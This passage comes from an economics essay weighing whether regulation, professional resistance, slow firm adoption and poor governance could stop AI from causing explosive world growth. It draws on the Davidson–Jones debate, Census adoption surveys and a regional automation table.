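If a doctor must approve medical advice prepared by AI, growth in output depends on how long each approval takes. A doctor who spends a tenth as long checking each case can handle ten times as many. Output that grows by 30% a year takes almost nine years to rise tenfold, so this arrangement could support explosive growth in medical advice for that long. After that, growth would depend on training more doctors or checking less carefully. Doctors who are legally responsible for mistakes may not want to check less carefully, and may never cut the time to a tenth in the first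 place.

Recent rules show that organised workers and professions can reserve a task for people even after machines become able to do it. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, one of the services Davidson had in mind. Licensed therapists there may still use it for administrative and supporting work, but must make the therapeutic decisions themselves. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 that rules out fully automated port equipment, but lets employers introduce partly automated machines on conditions that protect jobs. Both cases are narrow, and the dockworkers' contract expires in 2030.

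Growth on this scale would also make it much easier to compensate the losers. Wages are about two-thirds of output. After two years of 30% growth, output would be 69% higher, and the increase alone could pay every worker their old wage even if they all stopped working. But workers would have to give up their bargaining power before the growth arrived, and rely on a promise that later governments and the owners of the machines might break. Some workers, such as pilots, may also value their jobs for reasons other than the salary.

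It is unclear when such resistance would be strongest. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments, questions the usual assumption that political conflict begins only after machines have displaced workers. Its list of possible responses includes rules on the pace and terms of deployment, which governments could impose in advance. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), restricting AI becomes more disruptive, and so less popular, as businesses, armies and households come to depend on it, although job losses could turn the public against it. Together, the papers suggest that opponents would find it easier to block AI early, when few people depend on it, but would have more supporters later, when more people had lost their jobs.

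### Why existing technology has not spread

Jones's more basic reason for doubting that societies would adopt new technology quickly was that most people live in countries that do not fully use existing technology. Consumption in those countries is a fifth, a twentieth or even a hundredth of the level in the richest countries. He attributed much of this to bad governance. Better machines do not help much where officials demand bribes, courts do not enforce contracts, or armed groups may seize factories.

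Davidson saw these gaps as an opportunity, and made the same comparison with the rich as he had in his reply to Vollrath. If AI let everyone consume $1 million a year, up from his figure of $10,000 for average income worldwide, GWP per person would rise 100-fold, which takes just under 18 years at 30% annual growth. He thought this would not require much new infrastructure. The houses, cars and hospitals of the rich already exist, so no new kinds would be needed, but giving them to eight billion people would mean building an enormous number of them.

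Jones objected that this was catch-up growth, in which poorer countries approach the income of richer ones by adopting their methods, whereas models of AI and growth cover the progress of the most advanced economies. Anyone who relies on catch-up growth needs to explain how AI would fix weak property rights, corruption and civil conflict, and he had not seen such an explanation. Poverty within the United States has also lasted for reasons that those models leave out.

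His objection covers only part of Davidson's example. Bringing everyone up to the US average income would multiply GWP sixfold, which accounts for less than seven of the 18 years. Over the other 11, average world income would have to rise above that of any large country today. Catch-up could therefore help growth reach 30%, but it couldn't sustain that rate for the decade that Davidson's forecasts require.

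Davidson replied that poor countries also lack skilled workers, and that AI could supply the missing skills fairly directly. As evidence, he mentioned that cognitive test results account for much of the difference in income between countries, and that skilled people who move to poor countries usually still earn high salaries.

Research on migrants gives him considerable support. If countries differed only in their institutions and equipment, a worker who moved from a poor country to a rich one should gain the whole difference in income. In a 2018 paper, Lutz Hendricks and Todd Schoellman compared immigrants' earnings before and after they moved to the United States and found that their wages rose by less than half of the gap in output per worker. They concluded that skills account for between half and two-thirds of the gap, with a best estimate of 60%. Ben Jones had argued in a 2014 paper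 that standard methods could greatly understate the importance of skills. Other economists dispute how much of the gap is due to skills, because workers may look more skilled where institutions and technology make better use of them.

If skills explain 60% of the income gap on a proportional scale, supplying all the missing skills to a country with a sixteenth of US income would raise its income about fivefold (16^0.6 is 5.3), to only a third of the US level. Applying the same share to the sixfold gap between the world and the United States gives a rough estimate of a threefold rise in GWP, or about four years of growth at 30%. These gains are possible only if AI can replace every missing skill, including those of nurses and electricians, and people have the devices, power supply and employers to use it. Davidson is right that AI could do much for poor countries even before they reduce corruption,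 but the extra growth would end after a few years, and Jones attributes the remaining gap to governance.

By 2026 Jones was more hopeful about adoption in rich countries. In his talk he said AI might suit services that economies have struggled to improve, such as medical diagnosis and legal work, and that this could raise growth. He still expected bottlenecks to keep the acceleration modest.

### How quickly firms are adopting AI

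The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% had by late 2025. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, which raised the figure to about 18%. Lichtenberg reports that it had reached 25% by December 2026, and that 28% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later.

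Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the bureau's October figures, which show a rate of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49. Surveys of workers and executives give higher numbers. About 41% of US workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The results differ partly because most US businesses are very small, and because employees sometimes use AI before their firm has formally adopted it.

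A rise from 18% to 25% in about a year is fast. At seven points a year, every US business would be using AI in about 11 years, whereas Britain and the United States took some 70 years to electrify. Firms have also stopped overestimating how quickly they will adopt AI. In 2023, according to a US government paper described by TechInformed, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%. Adoption is now 2.3 points above what they predicted six months ago.

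AI use is still shallow, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in no more than three business functions, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. Executives in a survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year.

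This is strong evidence that existing firms take years to reorganise around a new tool, as Jones would expect. It is weaker evidence about Davidson's case, because these firms had mostly used AI to help employees with parts of their jobs. A system that could replace a whole worker would require less reorganisation. New companies could also build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals, and Jones noted in his talk that AI seems to be making companies cheaper to found. Because there have been few job cuts, nobody has yet seen how voters would react to mass displacement.

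### Whether one region would be enough

Davidson's main reply to the political objection was that resistance would have to succeed everywhere. If only one region allowed AI and robots to automate its economy, its output would grow explosively. Others would then probably follow, or that region would come to dominate GWP. The argument assumes that AI would cause explosive growth if politics did not interfere, and it needs four further premises:

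1. At least one region lets AI and robots take over most work.
2. It can obtain the chips, energy and materials it needs.
3. Other countries do not stop it.
4. Others copy it, or it grows large enough to raise world growth above 30% by itself.

Jones's point about governance counts against the first half of the fourth premise. Many countries have failed to copy the methods that made others rich, even after seeing them work for two centuries. The second half depends on the region's size, not on imitation. If the region grew by exactly 30% while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world growth would approach 30% but never reach it. The table shows how long world growth would take to reach 30% if the region grew faster.

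| Region's initial share of GWP | Years until GWP grows by 30%, if the region grows by 40% | If the region grows by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 13 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 |
| 25% | 7 | 4 |

The delays are short compared with the time left until 2100. But in the 40% column, a region that began with a quarter of world output would have to grow tenfold before world growth reached 30%, and one that began with 1% more than 450-fold. A small country would run out of land and power long before then, unless it could build its factories and data centres elsewhere. So the argument is much stronger for the United States or China than for a permissive city-state.

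Even a large region needs supplies from abroad. A handful of companies in a few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and in 2022 the United States restricted sales of such chips to China. The region would also have to sell something to pay for its imports. Other countries could tax its exports to protect their own workers, and even if they didn't, a large increase in exports would lower the prices it received. Over time the region could use its AI to replace many imports with its own production, but it would have to build more factories first.

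Rivals might instead agree to slow automation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents a scenario in which such an agreement collapses because any country that cheats captures world markets. The scenario is not evidence, but the incentive it describes is real. Jones himself said in 2026 that competition between great powers was probably weakening the world's ability to regulate AI. He was worried about weapons and security, but his remark supports Davidson's first premise, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to overrule doctors and dockworkers who resist automation. The same fear could undermine the third premise, because a country might resort to blockade or sabotage if its rival was about to become many times richer and able to turn that wealth into military power.

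The remaining possibility is a worldwide agreement that holds. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because it would have to last for decades while better software and cheaper chips made powerful AI easier to build in secret. They cite Britain, where smugglers took skilled workers and machines out of the country despite the government's efforts to stop them from the 1780s to the 1840s. But a data centre is harder to smuggle than a drawing of a spinning machine, and Britain was eager to use the technology it was trying to keep for itself. Governments that feared AI would also try to prevent its use at home.

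Their other comparison is with nuclear weapons, where control has been imperfect but fairly effective, since only nine countries have them some eighty years after the first test. An equally effective agreement on AI would still leave nine countries free to automate, and Davidson's argument needs only one, provided it is large. The argument would fail only if every large economy held back, and for his forecast to fail, they would have to hold back for most of this century.
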